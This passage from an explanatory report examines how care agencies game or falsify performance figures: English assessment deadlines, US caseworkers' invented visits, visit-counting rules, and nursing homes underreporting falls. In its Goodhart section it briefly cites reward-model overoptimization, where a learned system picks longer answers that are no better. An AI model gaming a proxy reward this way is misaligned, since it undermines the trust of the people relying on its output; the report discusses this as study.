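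Using data from 2009 to 2014, the years with comparable figures, Hood and colleagues found no link between finishing assessments on time and re-referrals. Councils with more referrals relative to their population were as likely to meet the deadlines as councils with fewer. The busier councils may have had more staff, or they may have taken the shortcuts that the fieldworkers saw, but these figures cannot show which.

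Re-referrals were more common in councils that turned away a larger share of referrals without an assessment, closed more cases within three months, or relied more on temporary agency social workers. This fits well with the fieldwork, since a team that closes cases to clear its inbox is likely to hear about some of those children again.

Re-referrals are an imperfect measure of safety, though. While a case is open, a new concern about the child usually goes into the existing file, so a council that keeps cases open for two years will have fewer re-referrals even if its help does no good. The council also decides what to log as a referral, and a neighbor whose first call led to nothing may not call again. These problems could hide a benefit of meeting the deadlines. Yet after 13 years of collecting figures, the government had almost none about what happened to the children except re-referrals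 and repeat plans, which both count failures.

Councils that met deadlines tended to get better inspection results. Hood and colleagues built a statistical model to predict which councils Ofsted would rate "inadequate" in 2012 or 2013. It correctly identified 68 percent of the councils that got this rating and 94 percent of those that did not. The main predictors were late initial assessments, re-referrals and agency staff. Based on the model's coefficients, a council that finished ten percentage points more of its initial assessments on time had about 40 percent lower odds of being rated inadequate.

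Late assessments may therefore be a sign that a department is badly run. But Ofsted's inspectors also see these figures before they rate a department, so the model may partly be predicting how inspectors react to them. Inspectors relied too much on such figures when they rated Haringey "good".

To see how councils responded to failing an inspection, Hood and colleagues then compared 12 councils that Ofsted had rated inadequate with 16 that had similarly poor figures but did not get the rating, half of them because Ofsted had not inspected them. A year later, the failed councils had typically raised the share of core assessments finished on time by almost 16 percentage points, compared with about 4 points in the other group. They had also spent much more money. Yet re-referrals fell slightly in both groups, and no further in the failed councils. Repeat plans became more common in 83 percent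 of the failed councils and 44 percent of the others. None of these differences is statistically significant on its own, because the groups are small. The pattern is what we would expect if councils responded to a bad rating by improving the numbers that inspectors look at.

### A deadline that worked

When a council believes a child is at risk of serious harm at home, it can ask a court to decide where the child should live. These cases, known as care proceedings, lasted an average of 56 weeks in 2011, and many children spent that time in temporary homes. Since 2014 the law has required courts in England and Wales to finish them within 26 weeks, apart from exceptional cases.

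Three London boroughs (Westminster, Kensington and Chelsea, and Hammersmith and Fulham) tested the limit from April 2012 to March 2013. *Making a target work* compares the 90 cases the boroughs started that year with the 90 they had started the year before. One of the researchers had warned that shortening the court stage might only move the delay into the months before or after it, like toothpaste squeezed in a tube.

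| | Year before | Pilot year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of court case (median) | 49 weeks | 27 weeks |
| Wait from the council's meeting with its lawyers to the first hearing (median) | 8 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Wait to move to a permanent home after the case, for children who had to move (mean) | 30 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Children who stayed in one place throughout the case | 42% | 71% |
| Children with a serious problem within two years | 22% | 16% |

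Waits before and after court also got shorter, although neither had a target. The courts did not seem to become harsher on parents. They approved plans for 48 percent of the children to live with a parent, compared with 43 percent the year before, a difference that could be chance. "Serious problems" were slightly less common in the pilot year; these included placement breakdowns, new concerns about abuse, running away and further court cases.

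That last result shows no sign of harm but doesn't rule it out. The researchers had no follow-up data on 26 of the 131 children from the earlier year and 13 of the 125 from the pilot. If all 13 had serious problems and none of the 26 did, the rates would be 25 percent for the pilot and 18 percent for the year before. The pilot year also included twice as many cases about newborn babies. Children with serious problems were older on average than the others, so the pilot group would probably have done better anyway.

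Some decisions seem to have suffered. Social workers worried most about relatives and family friends who offered to take a child. These relatives and friends might learn about the case late and then have only weeks to decide whether to bring up a child they hardly knew, while a social worker rushed to assess them. But when the researchers interviewed eight social workers and the pilot's case manager in 2016, none wanted to go back to the old system.

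*Making a target work* attributes the success to how the boroughs introduced the limit. The councils, the courts and the service that represents children in court planned it together, and many staff already thought that long cases were bad for children. The boroughs were fairly wealthy and paid for a case manager, who helped social workers write shorter, sharper reports and stepped in when a case stalled. The limit was also flexible, and just over half of the pilot cases went past it. The assessment teams of 2007 had a fixed deadline and no extra staff.

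People outside the council also scrutinise court cases more closely than assessments, a difference that probably mattered, though the study does not discuss it. A council can record its own assessment as complete, but only a court can end a court case, and it keeps its own record of the date. The parents, their lawyers and the child's guardian (an independent social worker whom the court appoints) all read the council's evidence and can challenge it before a judge, so a social worker who left out the pages about the child would soon be challenged. By contrast, the busiest assessment teams often did not have time to tell the person who had made a referral that they had closed the case, so the person most likely to object did not have the opportunity.

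Courts are an imperfect check because they also have to meet the 26-week limit. Social workers said that when a relative came forward late, courts were reluctant to postpone the final hearing and pressed for a quick assessment. One described a case in which she thought the court had made a care order just to "tick the box", before anyone had settled whether the child's placement was suitable. The case counted as finished on time, but if the placement went well, the council would have to go back to court to have the order lifted.

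## How have US child-welfare agencies produced false or flattering figures?

American child-welfare figures can be false because caseworkers record visits they never made, or misleading because agencies report honestly under rules that leave some children out of the count. Criminal investigations have shown that caseworkers do invent visits, but nobody knows how often. The counting rules can change a published figure much more than one caseworker's inventions can.

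### Moffat County, Colorado

The best-documented case comes from Moffat County, in rural northwest Colorado. Prosecutors there charged a caseworker with forgery and abuse of public records for allegedly writing up visits to children she had never seen (The Colorado Sun, 2022).

Colorado's counties run their own child protection, and the state scores them on how well they respond to reports of abuse and whether caseworkers meet the child in person on time. In 2019, state officials saw from the scores that Moffat County's performance was getting worse. Counties have 60 days to finish an assessment, and that fall Moffat had about 100 overdue, going back more than a year.

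State and county officials at first thought staff had done the work but not entered it in the state's database, according to The Colorado Sun. This was plausible because ten people had left the county's human services department between March and November. Everyone in the child-protection division was new except a supervisor and the caseworker later accused of fraud. An auditor hired by the county counted 120 open cases and found that 90 percent belonged to that caseworker. The director had her work only on closing them. After a month she had finished 13, and the director fired her.

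By April 2020 the county had found 36 assessments with no documentation. The caseworker said she had made the visits and had notes on them, but in many cases she had no notes to show.

Her successor soon found a worse problem in the first file she looked into. It described a little girl's bedroom, but when she mentioned the earlier visit to the girl's mother, the mother asked what visit she meant and who had made it. The auditor then picked more of the old files at random, and the two women found the same problem, according to the arrest warrant obtained by The Colorado Sun.

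That July the state brought in 15 caseworkers from nine other counties for two weeks to review about 250 files. They redid about 80 assessments from the beginning, knocking on doors to check that people were safe. Investigators eventually found false details in at least 50 cases. One report described a mother of four who had cervical cancer, was studying nursing and had been through a house fire with her family. None of this was true, and the five-month-old baby it described did not exist.

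Several families told reporters that nobody had ever come. One mother had repeatedly called the police and the county about an adult who was giving her 15-year-old son methamphetamine. She got no answer and eventually sent her son to live with his brother in another state. Almost three years later, one of the visiting caseworkers came to check the file with her. The Colorado Sun reported that, according to the file, a caseworker had seen her son and contacted the adult, but the mother said this was a lie.

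According to state records, no child was found to have been injured or killed because of the false reports, but this does not rule out other harm. The boy's mother had asked for help with a specific danger, and the file recorded that the county had dealt with it.

The caseworker told the investigator that she had too many cases and too little training, wrote her reports from memory, and sometimes mixed up families, but she did not admit to making anything up. The department had only 48 percent of its staff at the time. Mixing up families could explain why a report gave a mother the wrong job, but it does not explain well why so many families had met no caseworker at all. No court has decided the matter. The arrest warrant dates from November 2021, and county officials said in May 2024 that she had still not been arrested (The Colorado Sun, 2024).

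### What the score showed meanwhile

Moffat's score fell because its work was late, not because some of it was false. An invented visit counts as a child seen on time if its recorded date meets the deadline. If the caseworker had made up all her reports and filed them on time, the score alone would have given the state no reason to look at the county.

The first attempt to fix the problem could easily have hidden it. A caseworker whose only job is to close 120 cases improves the county's figures each time she closes one, whether or not she has seen the child. The state would have seen the backlog shrink and might have concluded that its help had worked.

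Between July and December 2019, three members of the public told the Colorado Child Protection Ombudsman, an independent state office that handles child-welfare complaints, that caseworkers had not checked on children. One of the children was a baby whose caregivers had not refilled a prescription the baby needed to survive. The county had three days to see the baby, but the database had no record of a visit.

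The ombudsman, Stephanie Villafuerte, alerted the county and the state, and later asked why officials took seven more months to discover the fraud. But her office had found visits missing from the database, which could result from an overwhelmed department as well as from a dishonest caseworker. The invented visits looked complete, so a check for missing visits would not have found them.

### How other false visits came to light

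Caseworkers in Indiana must see each child in foster care every month, and the state's computer system alerts the supervisor if it has no record of a visit. Some caseworkers avoid the alert by filing a "placeholder entry", a note that more information will follow, which the system counts as a visit, according to *DCS Caseworker Falsifying Records* (Elliott, 2020), a report by the state's Inspector General.

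In 2018 a new supervisor in Allen County noticed, while reading his staff's entries, that one caseworker had left some out and written almost nothing in others. State policy required a photograph of the child and a completed form for each visit. For twelve children, investigators found no photographs at all and no forms for the disputed dates, and every child's caregiver said the visits had not happened. The caseworker admitted entering some wrong dates to stop the alert, but insisted that she had seen all the children assigned to her every month. She had 39 children on her caseload, and the legal limit was 17. Prosecutors charged her with nine counts in January 2020.

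The second Indiana case, described by Gore (2021) in *DCS Caseworker Falsification of Records*, also began with a supervisor, who sent back an assessment because it contained no evidence that the caseworker had contacted the family. The agency then contacted the parents or guardians in four of her cases, and all said they had never had the meetings she described. She had claimed no travel costs for those meetings, but she had claimed $16.86 for a trip to a school that had no record of her.

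The Inspector General's investigator estimated how long the caseworker would have needed to do the four assessments properly, and the total was 370 minutes, or a little over six hours. The caseworker said that she could not remember the families, that her caseload was heavy and that supervisors often pressed staff to close cases. She had found the allegations of neglect unsubstantiated in three of the cases and substantiated in the fourth, which left a mother with an official finding of neglect against her. The mother said the caseworker had not met her on the day in question.

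In Kansas, a former employee alerted the state in November 2020 to false records at St. Francis Ministries, a private contractor that manages foster care. St. Francis had already begun asking foster homes whether visits had taken place. It found that one worker had made up records of 165 contacts with 28 children between February and October, according to the Associated Press' *Investigation finds Kansas foster care provider falsified visit documents*. In August, St. Francis had fired another worker who had failed to meet foster carers.

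Supervisors in Larimer County, Colorado, began reviewing a caseworker's files in early summer 2023 because they were worried about her performance, according to the county's *Former caseworker arrested on 99 charges* (2023). The county's human services director credited its managers and internal processes. But a parent advocate told The Colorado Sun (2024) that she and several families had been complaining about the caseworker for months. 9News reported that other families could not have complained because they did not know a case about them existed. The caseworker pleaded guilty to three of the 99 counts. A judge sentenced her to 60 days on a work-release program and three years' probation, according to Denver7's *'Leaves a scar on the justice system'*.

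In an earlier Colorado case, in 2015, a Denver caseworker falsely recorded that she had checked on a newborn who had marijuana in her system. Two months later the baby's mother killed her. The caseworker pleaded guilty to forgery and official misconduct and got two years' probation. Nobody can know whether a real visit would have saved the baby, but colleagues who read the false record would have thought someone had checked on her.

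Most of these caseworkers were behind with their work or wrote entries with so little detail that a supervisor became suspicious. Others had already left their jobs. CBS4's *Former Caseworker Pleads Guilty In False Reporting Of Child Abuse Cases* reports that a review in Jefferson County, Colorado, found a caseworker's false entries only after she had quit. A caseworker who invents detailed visits, enters them on time and stays in her job is much less likely to be caught, so the known cases may exaggerate how often falsification occurs alongside overwork and untidy records.

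### Why there is no national rate

These are only the detected cases, so adding them up would not give the share of visits that are false. Even state officials may not know of every case. In one six-month period, Colorado counties told the state about 11 suspected incidents of falsification in nine of its 64 counties, but reporting was voluntary.

When ombudsman Villafuerte's office asked for details of the 11 incidents, the state's human services department refused, citing confidentiality. The office then filed a public-records request, and the department said it would charge $30 an hour for the work, according to The Colorado Sun (2024).

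Colorado has since tightened its rules. Under a policy approved in July 2024, a county must investigate suspected falsification even if the caseworker resigns. A county that confirms falsification must tell the state within three days, and the police and the child's parents within ten. The state can also now revoke a caseworker's certification for falsifying records, and since October 2025 anyone has been able to ask whether it has done so, as CO4Kids' *Information on Decertified Child Welfare Workers in Colorado* explains. These rules should give the state a better count of confirmed cases, but the count will still depend on how hard each county looks for falsification.

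Audits have found many other failings. HHS OIG sampled child abuse reports in four states and checked whether agencies had followed state requirements. According to *Thirty-Five Percent Is the Good News From Iowa's Child Protection Audit* (2026), a post on the blog Bureaucracy Times, agencies had missed a requirement in 35 of 100 reports in Iowa, 91 percent in West Virginia, 94 percent in Maine and 99 percent in Arkansas. These percentages don't directly measure false visits, since an agency can miss a requirement without making up a visit. They may also be hard to compare, because states have different requirements.

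Washington State did better when its auditor examined 33 child-protection investigations from the year to June 2025. The auditor found that the agency had completed all of them on time, according to The Center Square's *Washington's DCYF faces scrutiny over child abuse casework and unlicensed provider oversight*. But as the Moffat County case shows, a record that an investigation was completed on time doesn't prove that anyone saw the child.

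To estimate how many visit records are false, an auditor would have to pick recorded visits at random and ask the families or foster carers whether they took place. The samples above consist of abuse reports and investigations. In Moffat, the auditor chose files at random, but only from those of a caseworker already under suspicion.

### How the monthly-visit rule counts children

Federal law requires caseworkers to visit children in foster care every month. 17sog's *The Ghost Visit*, an advocacy newsletter, quotes the law as requiring the number of monthly visits in a year to be at least 95 percent of the number needed to see every child every month. At least half the visits must be where the child lives.

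Suppose a state has 1,000 children in foster care for the whole year. They are due 12,000 visits, and the state meets the standard by making 11,400. The 600 missed visits could be spread so that most children miss no more than one, or they could all belong to 50 children whom nobody visited that year. The published percentage would be the same in both cases.

False visits hardly change the percentage either. St. Francis had 2,432 foster children in Kansas when the story broke, so it had to make roughly 21,900 monthly visits over the nine months when its employee was inventing contacts. Even if all 165 invented contacts had counted as monthly visits, they would have raised its rate by only about 0.75 of a percentage point, so the overall rate could be nearly accurate even if the records for 28 children were badly wrong.

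The federal rule requiring monthly visits covers only children who are officially in foster care. If a caseworker thinks a child is unsafe at home, she can ask a court to place the child in foster care or persuade the mother to let the grandmother take the child for a while. The child may end up living with the grandmother either way. But in the informal arrangement the state has not taken custody, so the child is not included in the foster-care count and the rule does not apply.

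This can change a state's result substantially. Suppose the state with 1,000 foster children makes 11,040 of its 12,000 visits, and 50 of the children get none.

With the 50 children in foster care: 11,040 ÷ 12,000 = 92.0%

With the 50 children living informally with relatives: 11,040 ÷ 11,400 = 96.8%

The state now meets the standard, although its caseworkers have made no extra visits. The move may have nothing to do with the figures, since a caseworker may think that a child is better off with her grandmother and without a court case. The example shows what the rule allows, but it is not evidence that states move children to relatives to raise their visit rates.

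State figures can also make performance look worse than it is. *The Ghost Visit* contrasts the federal 95 percent standard with Connecticut, where 57.4 percent of children got the required two documented visits a month. But the federal standard requires only one. A state that saw every child exactly once a month would score 100 percent on the federal measure and zero on Connecticut's.

According to the same newsletter, Congress removed the last penalty for missing the standard, effective October 2025. If so, states have less reason to meet it, but also less to exaggerate their figures.

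### Repeat abuse that nobody confirms

The federal measure of repeat abuse is the percentage of children with a confirmed case who have another within twelve months. The agency's own decisions determine two of the three factors in it:

repeat rate = share of children reported again × share of those whom the agency investigates × share of investigated cases it confirms

Suppose 1,000 children have a confirmed case and somebody reports 300 of them again within a year.

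| What the agency does with the 300 children | Investigated | Confirmed | Recorded repeat rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investigates all and confirms a third | 300 | 100 | 10% |
| Investigates all and confirms a fifth | 300 | 60 | 6% |
| Investigates two-thirds and confirms a fifth of those | 200 | 40 | 4% |

The recorded rate falls by more than half, even though the same 300 children were reported again. An agency that confirms fewer second reports will probably confirm fewer first reports too, so it will start with fewer than 1,000 children. This would cancel the effect only if the remaining children were much more likely to be reported again. If 40 percent of them were, instead of 30 percent, the rate in the second row would be 8 percent, still below the original 10 percent.

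An agency can stop reports at the first step, as Moffat County did. In one of the three complaints to the ombudsman, a resident said that local authorities had not followed up reports that two children were being sexually abused. The county had received eight reports about these children in nine months and decided that none warranted review. As a result, none of the eight could add to the county's recorded repeat abuse, even if they were true.

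False assessments also affect this measure. The Indiana caseworker who had not met the four families recorded three cases as unsubstantiated, which kept them out of the count of confirmed neglect, but the fourth was included. Her false assessments could therefore have made the agency's figures look better or worse.

An agency may have legitimate reasons to confirm fewer reports. Some reports are malicious or mistaken, and confirming them on weak evidence can seriously harm a family. Many states also send less serious reports to a separate program that offers help without deciding whether anyone abused the child. Recorded repeat abuse could therefore fall because agencies confirmed fewer reports, for good or bad reasons, or because children were safer. Distinguishing these explanations would require at least the number of children reported again, whether or not the agency confirmed the report.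 England's re-referral figures come closer to this.

### Caseloads, late entries and disputed audits

The agencies have a reasonable defense on workload. A study by Colorado's human services department found that the state was short of 343 caseworkers. The Indiana caseworker with 39 children had more than twice the legal maximum, so she couldn't have given each child the time that the legal limit was meant to allow. This doesn't excuse inventing a visit, since she could have left the entry blank and let the alert go to her supervisor. But the agency had given her so many cases that an accurate record would have shown the agency was failing.

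After another suspected case of falsification at Denver's human services agency, a spokeswoman said that the agency had "zero tolerance" for false records and that the vast majority of caseworkers were diligent, according to ArcaMax, a news syndicator. She may well be right about the caseworkers, but nobody can prove or disprove it without a national rate of falsification.

The defense that contacts were entered late is harder to dismiss, because it is sometimes true. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed foster-care records from 2012 to 2017. For 33 of 150 children, auditors found no evidence of the two contacts that caseworkers must have with a child in the first 30 days. For 30 of the 150, caseworkers entered a total of 162 contacts after the agency's own 30-day limit for recording them. One child had 23 late entries, made between 35 and 244 days after the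 contacts.

The state's Office of Children and Family Services rejected the findings and called the recommendations "irrelevant" and "nonsensical". It argued that auditors should not judge it by standards not found in any law or regulation, although the auditors had used its own internal standards. It also sent extra records, some six months after the preliminary findings. It said these contradicted at least one error for half of the children and about a third of the individual findings.

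If all of that evidence was good, the auditors had counted some real visits as missing. But some of the records showed that staff had met a requirement only after the auditors raised it. In one case, a caseworker entered a July 2015 contact 427 days later, nine days after the auditors had visited the site. The contact may have happened as she described it, but after 14 months an auditor could not tell from the entry whether she was catching up on her paperwork or inventing a contact to fill a gap the auditors had just found.

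Poor records can also make an agency look worse than it is. Washington's auditor found no proof that two caseworkers had completed the legally required training for interviewing children in serious abuse cases. The agency replied that one had finished the course in June 2024 but that nobody had updated the file.

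## Why does it matter that the people served cannot contradict the report?

An auditor can expose a provider's false report, and so can the person it describes, because she was there. Auditors check only a small share of reports, so if that person can't contradict the report, the provider is less likely to be caught and the penalty has to be much larger to deter the same lie. The evidence on falls does not fit this argument neatly, because nursing homes report falls least fully for the residents who seem best able to speak up.

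### A model of the decision to lie

Suppose a provider gains G from a false report, for example through the extra income that a better rating brings. It loses F if somebody exposes the report, and F includes any of the gain it has to pay back. Let c be the chance that the beneficiary contradicts the report, and a the chance that an audit catches it. The lie survives only if neither happens. If the two are independent, the chance of detection is

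p = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − a)

and lying pays when G > pF.

If beneficiaries contradict 30 percent of false reports and audits catch 2 percent, a false report goes undetected with probability 0.70 × 0.98 = 0.686, so the probability of detection, p, is 0.314. Lying becomes unprofitable once the penalty, F, exceeds G ÷ 0.314, or about 3.2 times the gain, G. A penalty of about $32,000 would therefore deter a home that stood to gain $10,000. If beneficiaries never contradict a report, p falls to 0.02 and the penalty must exceed 50G, or $500,000 for the same home.

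| Chance of contradiction | Chance of detection, with 2% from audits | Penalty needed to deter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 31.4% | 3.2G |
| 10% | 11.8% | 8.5G |
| 5% | 6.9% | 14.5G |
| 1% | 3.0% | 34G |
| 0% | 2.0% | 50G |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few percentage points. Raising the chance of contradiction from zero to 5 percent cuts the necessary penalty by about 70 percent. If contradiction were impossible, auditors would have to catch 31.4 percent of false reports, almost 16 times as many as before, to provide the same protection as in the top row.

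Very large penalties are a poor substitute, partly because a home cannot pay more than it has. They are also unfair to careless providers. Suppose 100 homes each make an innocent mistake that an investigator cannot distinguish from a lie. In the top row, about 31 of them pay 3.2G each. In the bottom row, two homes pay the same total, at 50G each, and the other 98 pay nothing.

For most of the falls that nursing homes fail to report, the penalty for the omission is close to zero, so even a high chance of detection would not deter them.

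### Honesty and error

Homes report more than half of the falls that count against them, and thousands of homes report over 80 percent, whereas the model, taken literally, predicts that they would leave out almost all such falls. Many people evidently tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. One way to include this is to add a term, H, for how much a person minds lying even if nobody finds out, so that lying is worthwhile only when G > pF + H. For a nurse who takes pride in accurate records, H may be higher than any rating bonus. A manager who tells her that every home misreports lowers H without changing the chance of detection.

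The model also leaves out error. A nurse who forgets to enter a broken hip has not weighed G against pF, and a larger penalty will do little to prevent a mistake she doesn't know she is making. Contradiction can help in a way the formula does not capture, because a daughter who points out the missing broken hip corrects the record whether the nurse forgot it or hid it.

### Rewarding one task among several

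Economists usually study reporting and rewards as a relationship between a principal, who pays for work, and an agent, who does it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered jobs with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Because the agent's attention is limited, paying more for one task draws effort away from the others. Their main example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores, which may lead teachers to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

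In their starkest result, a builder is renovating a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the renovation is worthless to her without those qualities, and that an hour spent on either task takes the builder the same effort. Any bonus for punctuality then leads him to put all his effort into punctuality, so the best contract pays a fixed fee and no bonus. This result depends on the assumption that people will do some good work without a bonus, much as the cost H depends on the assumption that some people will be honest without an audit.

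English social workers behaved much as this theory predicts when they met their deadlines and left the pages about the child blank, which didn't require anyone to lie. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy would be to make less depend on the measured task, which in the detection model means lowering G, the gain from lying. But if the penalty stays at 3.2 times the original gain and the chance of contradiction drops from 30 percent to zero, the gain must fall by about 94 percent before lying stops being worthwhile. With so little at stake, the rating would hardly motivate anyone to improve care either.

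Holmstrom and Milgrom also allow for agents who manipulate the measure. They mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina whom officials caught in 1989 giving her classes answers to a statewide test. But in their model the principal receives the benefit of the work, even when she cannot measure it well enough to write it into a contract. For example, a homeowner knows if her builder was rude. CMS pays for much of the care in nursing homes and publishes the ratings, but the residents receive the care. CMS therefore has no experience of the care to compare with the ratings unless residents or their families report theirs.

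### Which kind of Goodhart effect is each form of gaming?

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that Goodhart's law is closely related to Campbell's law. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure they will face to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was police departments judged by the share of crimes they solved. Some did not record a complaint until they had solved the crime, which was hard to check because nobody else kept a record of complaints. The victims knew they had complained, but they would not have known whether the statistics included their complaints.

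The false schizophrenia diagnoses in nursing homes fit both halves of Campbell's law. They made the antipsychotic rate meaningless and led staff to treat residents for an illness they didn't have.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of Goodhart effects. Most of the tricks in nursing homes and child welfare are the adversarial kind.

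| Kind | How the measure fails | Examples in care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | It tracks the goal only roughly, so the best scores owe something to luck or error | A family picks the home with the lowest published fall rate and gets one that forgets to record falls |
| Extremal | It tracks the goal in the normal range but not at extremes | A home gets its falls close to zero by discouraging residents from walking |
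| Causal | It goes along with the goal without causing it, so improving the measure does nothing for the goal | A council speeds up its assessments, but just as many children come back |
| Adversarial | Somebody manipulates it | Invented visits, false diagnoses, falls left out on purpose, families turned away to improve the on-time rate, extra staff for the two-week form, patients sent to the hospital before they count |

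*Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, illustrates the regressional kind with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest person available is probably not the best player. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates the causal kind with an example from machine learning. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are often long, but a system that learns to select for length will pick longer answers that are no better.

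Some cases belong in two rows. A team leader who closes a case after one hurried visit is manipulating the on-time rate. The officials who set the deadline may have made a causal mistake by assuming that councils would protect children better if they worked as fast as well-run councils do.

The detection model applies only to adversarial cases that involve a false report. If a caseworker invents a visit, the family can contradict her. But if a home hires extra nurses for two weeks and reports them truthfully, a resident can complain that they have since left, but the report is still true. Likewise, if staff keep a resident in her chair so that she won't fall, a report that she didn't fall is true.

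A measure that people optimize too hard can become useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, and prove that the outcome depends on how the gaps between measure and goal are distributed. The strong form is more likely when the distribution has a long tail, with a few enormous gaps. If every nursing home understated its falls by a similar small amount, the home with the lowest published rate would still be one of the safest. But if a few homes left out nearly all their falls, they would rank near the top, and the families who looked hardest for a low rate would be the most likely to choose one of them.

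### Do homes report more about people who can speak up?

The Inspector General's figures suggest that providers report falls less fully when the person who fell can describe what happened. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the risk of contradiction kept providers honest. The pattern appears in both nursing homes and home-health agencies, which send nurses and therapists to people's homes. This table shows the share of serious falls that each left out.

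| Age of the person who fell | Nursing homes, 2022–23 | Home-health agencies, 2020–21 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 65 | 55% | 64% |
| 65–74 | 51% | 58% |
| 75–84 | 44% | 55% |
| 85 and over | 38% | 52% |

Age only roughly indicates who can complain. People under 65 qualify for Medicare only through disability or kidney failure, and some may find it as hard to complain as a much older resident with dementia. But they made up only 5 percent of the nursing-home residents who fell, and the same pattern continues among the older groups, although dementia becomes more common with age.

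Short-stay residents are a second case that fits this explanation poorly. Many are recovering from an operation and will soon go home, where they no longer depend on the staff they might complain about. Yet in HHS OIG's data, homes left out 54 percent of short-stay residents' falls, compared with 27 percent of long-stay residents' falls.

Length of stay could explain part of the age pattern if younger residents tend to have shorter stays. It cannot plausibly explain all of it, because nearly every fall among residents under 65 would then have to have happened during a short stay, compared with about 41 percent of falls among those aged 85 and over.

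A better test would compare residents with and without dementia. The Inspector General's office has information that could help, since 63 percent of the residents who fell were cognitively impaired, according to AGG's summary of the office's data. The office's report breaks down reporting rates by age, sex, length of stay and insurance, but not by cognitive impairment.

### Falls at home

Home-health patients should be better able than nursing-home residents to contradict a report, because they live in their own homes and many have a spouse or child with them. The agency must also report falls over the whole period of care, including those no staff member saw, and must draw on interviews with patients or their carers as well as its own records.

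HHS OIG nevertheless found that agencies had not reported 55 percent of 39,900 falls that put a patient in the hospital with a major injury between July 2020 and June 2021. For another 5,757 falls, it could not find the assessment that an agency must file when a patient is hospitalized. Counting those falls as unreported would raise the share to 61 percent.

Agencies left out 55.4 percent of falls among patients who lived alone and 54.8 percent among patients who lived with others, a difference small enough to be chance. This comparison is the closest either report comes to testing whether agencies report more falls when someone else could contradict them, because a husband who called the ambulance knows about the fall even if his wife cannot remember it. The test is weak, since people who live with relatives may be frailer, and the husband would not normally see what the agency reported.

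The agencies also had little reason to lie, so G in the model was small. CMS did not publish their fall rates until April 2022, and when HHS OIG reported in 2023, the measure still did not affect their star ratings or payments. They may have expected CMS to publish the rates, but an incentive this weak is unlikely to explain why more than half of the falls were missing. Most of the omissions were probably errors or neglect, which a penalty for lying would not have prevented.

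Differences by race were much larger than differences by living arrangement. Agencies left out 54 percent of white patients' falls, 64 percent of Hispanic patients', 65 percent of Black patients' and 66 percent of Asian patients'. Staff may listen less carefully to some patients or not share a language with them, so patients who know they fell are not properly heard. The agencies may also differ. Those with the highest share of patients of color left out 63 percent of falls overall, compared with 52 percent at those with the lowest share. The investigators did not study causes, so their figures cannot separate these explanations.

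### Knowing is not enough

The most likely reading is that being able to speak does little good if nobody shows people the report or asks them about it. The chance of contradiction is the product of three probabilities:

c = chance of knowing the facts × chance of seeing the report, for those who know × chance of a hearing, for those who know and see it

Suppose that 90 percent of younger residents and 40 percent of older ones could describe their fall accurately, but only 2 percent of either group ever see what the home reported. Even if everyone who objects gets a hearing, c is only 1.8 percent for the younger group and 0.8 percent for the older one. If audits catch another 2 percent of false reports, the chances of detection are 3.8 and 2.8 percent. The groups differ by 50 percentage points in their ability to describe the fall but by only 1 point in the chance of detection, so a home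 would have little reason to treat them differently.

The Colorado families show the same thing more clearly. They knew that no caseworker had come, but they had almost no chance of seeing the invented visits while the files stayed in the county's database, so they could not expose them. One mother, who already knew that no one had visited, exposed the false claim as soon as a new caseworker happened to mention it.

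This reading may defend the argument about contradiction too easily. If almost nobody sees the reports, the model predicts similar reporting for every group, so data on falls from such a system can neither confirm nor refute it. The reading also does not explain why reporting was worse for younger and short-stay residents, so something else must be causing those differences.

### Other explanations for the pattern

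Weaker record-keeping is the most likely explanation for short stays. Staff probably know long-stay residents better, and when a patient who has been in the home for ten days goes to the hospital, there may be no nurse who would ask why.

This problem is harder for home-health agencies, because their staff visit for a few hours at most. An agency must complete its assessment within 48 hours of learning that a patient is in the hospital, when she may be in surgery and hard to interview. A nurse could easily record the hospital stay without learning that a fall caused it.

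Staff may also look for falls where they expect them. Women and older residents had the highest rates of serious falls in nursing homes, according to HHS OIG, and homes also reported those groups' falls more fully. Homes left out 41 percent of women's falls and 48 percent of men's. Women don't seem so much more likely than men to contradict a report, so staff expectations explain that gap more naturally. But expectations don't explain the difference by length of stay. Short-stay residents had about three times the fall rate of long-stay residents, yet homes reported a much smaller share of their falls.

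The mix of homes may matter too. Short-stay patients may more often be in cities or in for-profit homes, where reporting is worse for everyone.

### A study that could decide

Researchers could start by using existing data to compare residents of the same home who had similar ages and lengths of stay but different scores on the MDS's test of mental ability. If homes report falls more fully for residents with good memories, then what residents know affects reporting in some way. The home may fear that these residents will expose a lie, or the residents may tell the nurse what happened, which makes honest record-keeping easier.

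An experiment could separate the two. Researchers would randomly assign homes to three groups. In the first, an outside office would send the resident and a relative a plain summary of what the home had reported after each hospital stay, with a number to call if it was wrong. In the second, staff would get a reminder to find out why the resident had gone to the hospital. The third group would carry on as usual. Researchers would then compare the homes' reports with hospital bills to see how many of the serious falls each group had reported.

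If poor record-keeping is the main problem, the reminder should work about as well as the summary and help most with short-stay residents. If contradiction matters in its own right, the summary should work better, especially for residents who can remember the fall or have a relative who knows about it. The researchers should also save each home's original entry, because more falls reported there would be evidence that expecting families to check deters underreporting. If the original entries do not change and homes only add falls after a family objects, contradiction is correcting records but not deterring underreporting.

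The experiment would not have to be very large. Researchers would need roughly 370 serious falls in each group to detect a rise in the reporting rate from 57 to 67 percent by the usual statistical standards. Homes with at least one such fall averaged 3.4 in HHS OIG's year of data, so about 110 homes per group would be enough for a one-year experiment. The number would probably have to be higher, perhaps 150 to 200, because each home tends to handle its falls the same way. Finding out whether the summary works better for residents without dementia would take at least four times as many.

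## Which checks catch false reports, and which do they miss?

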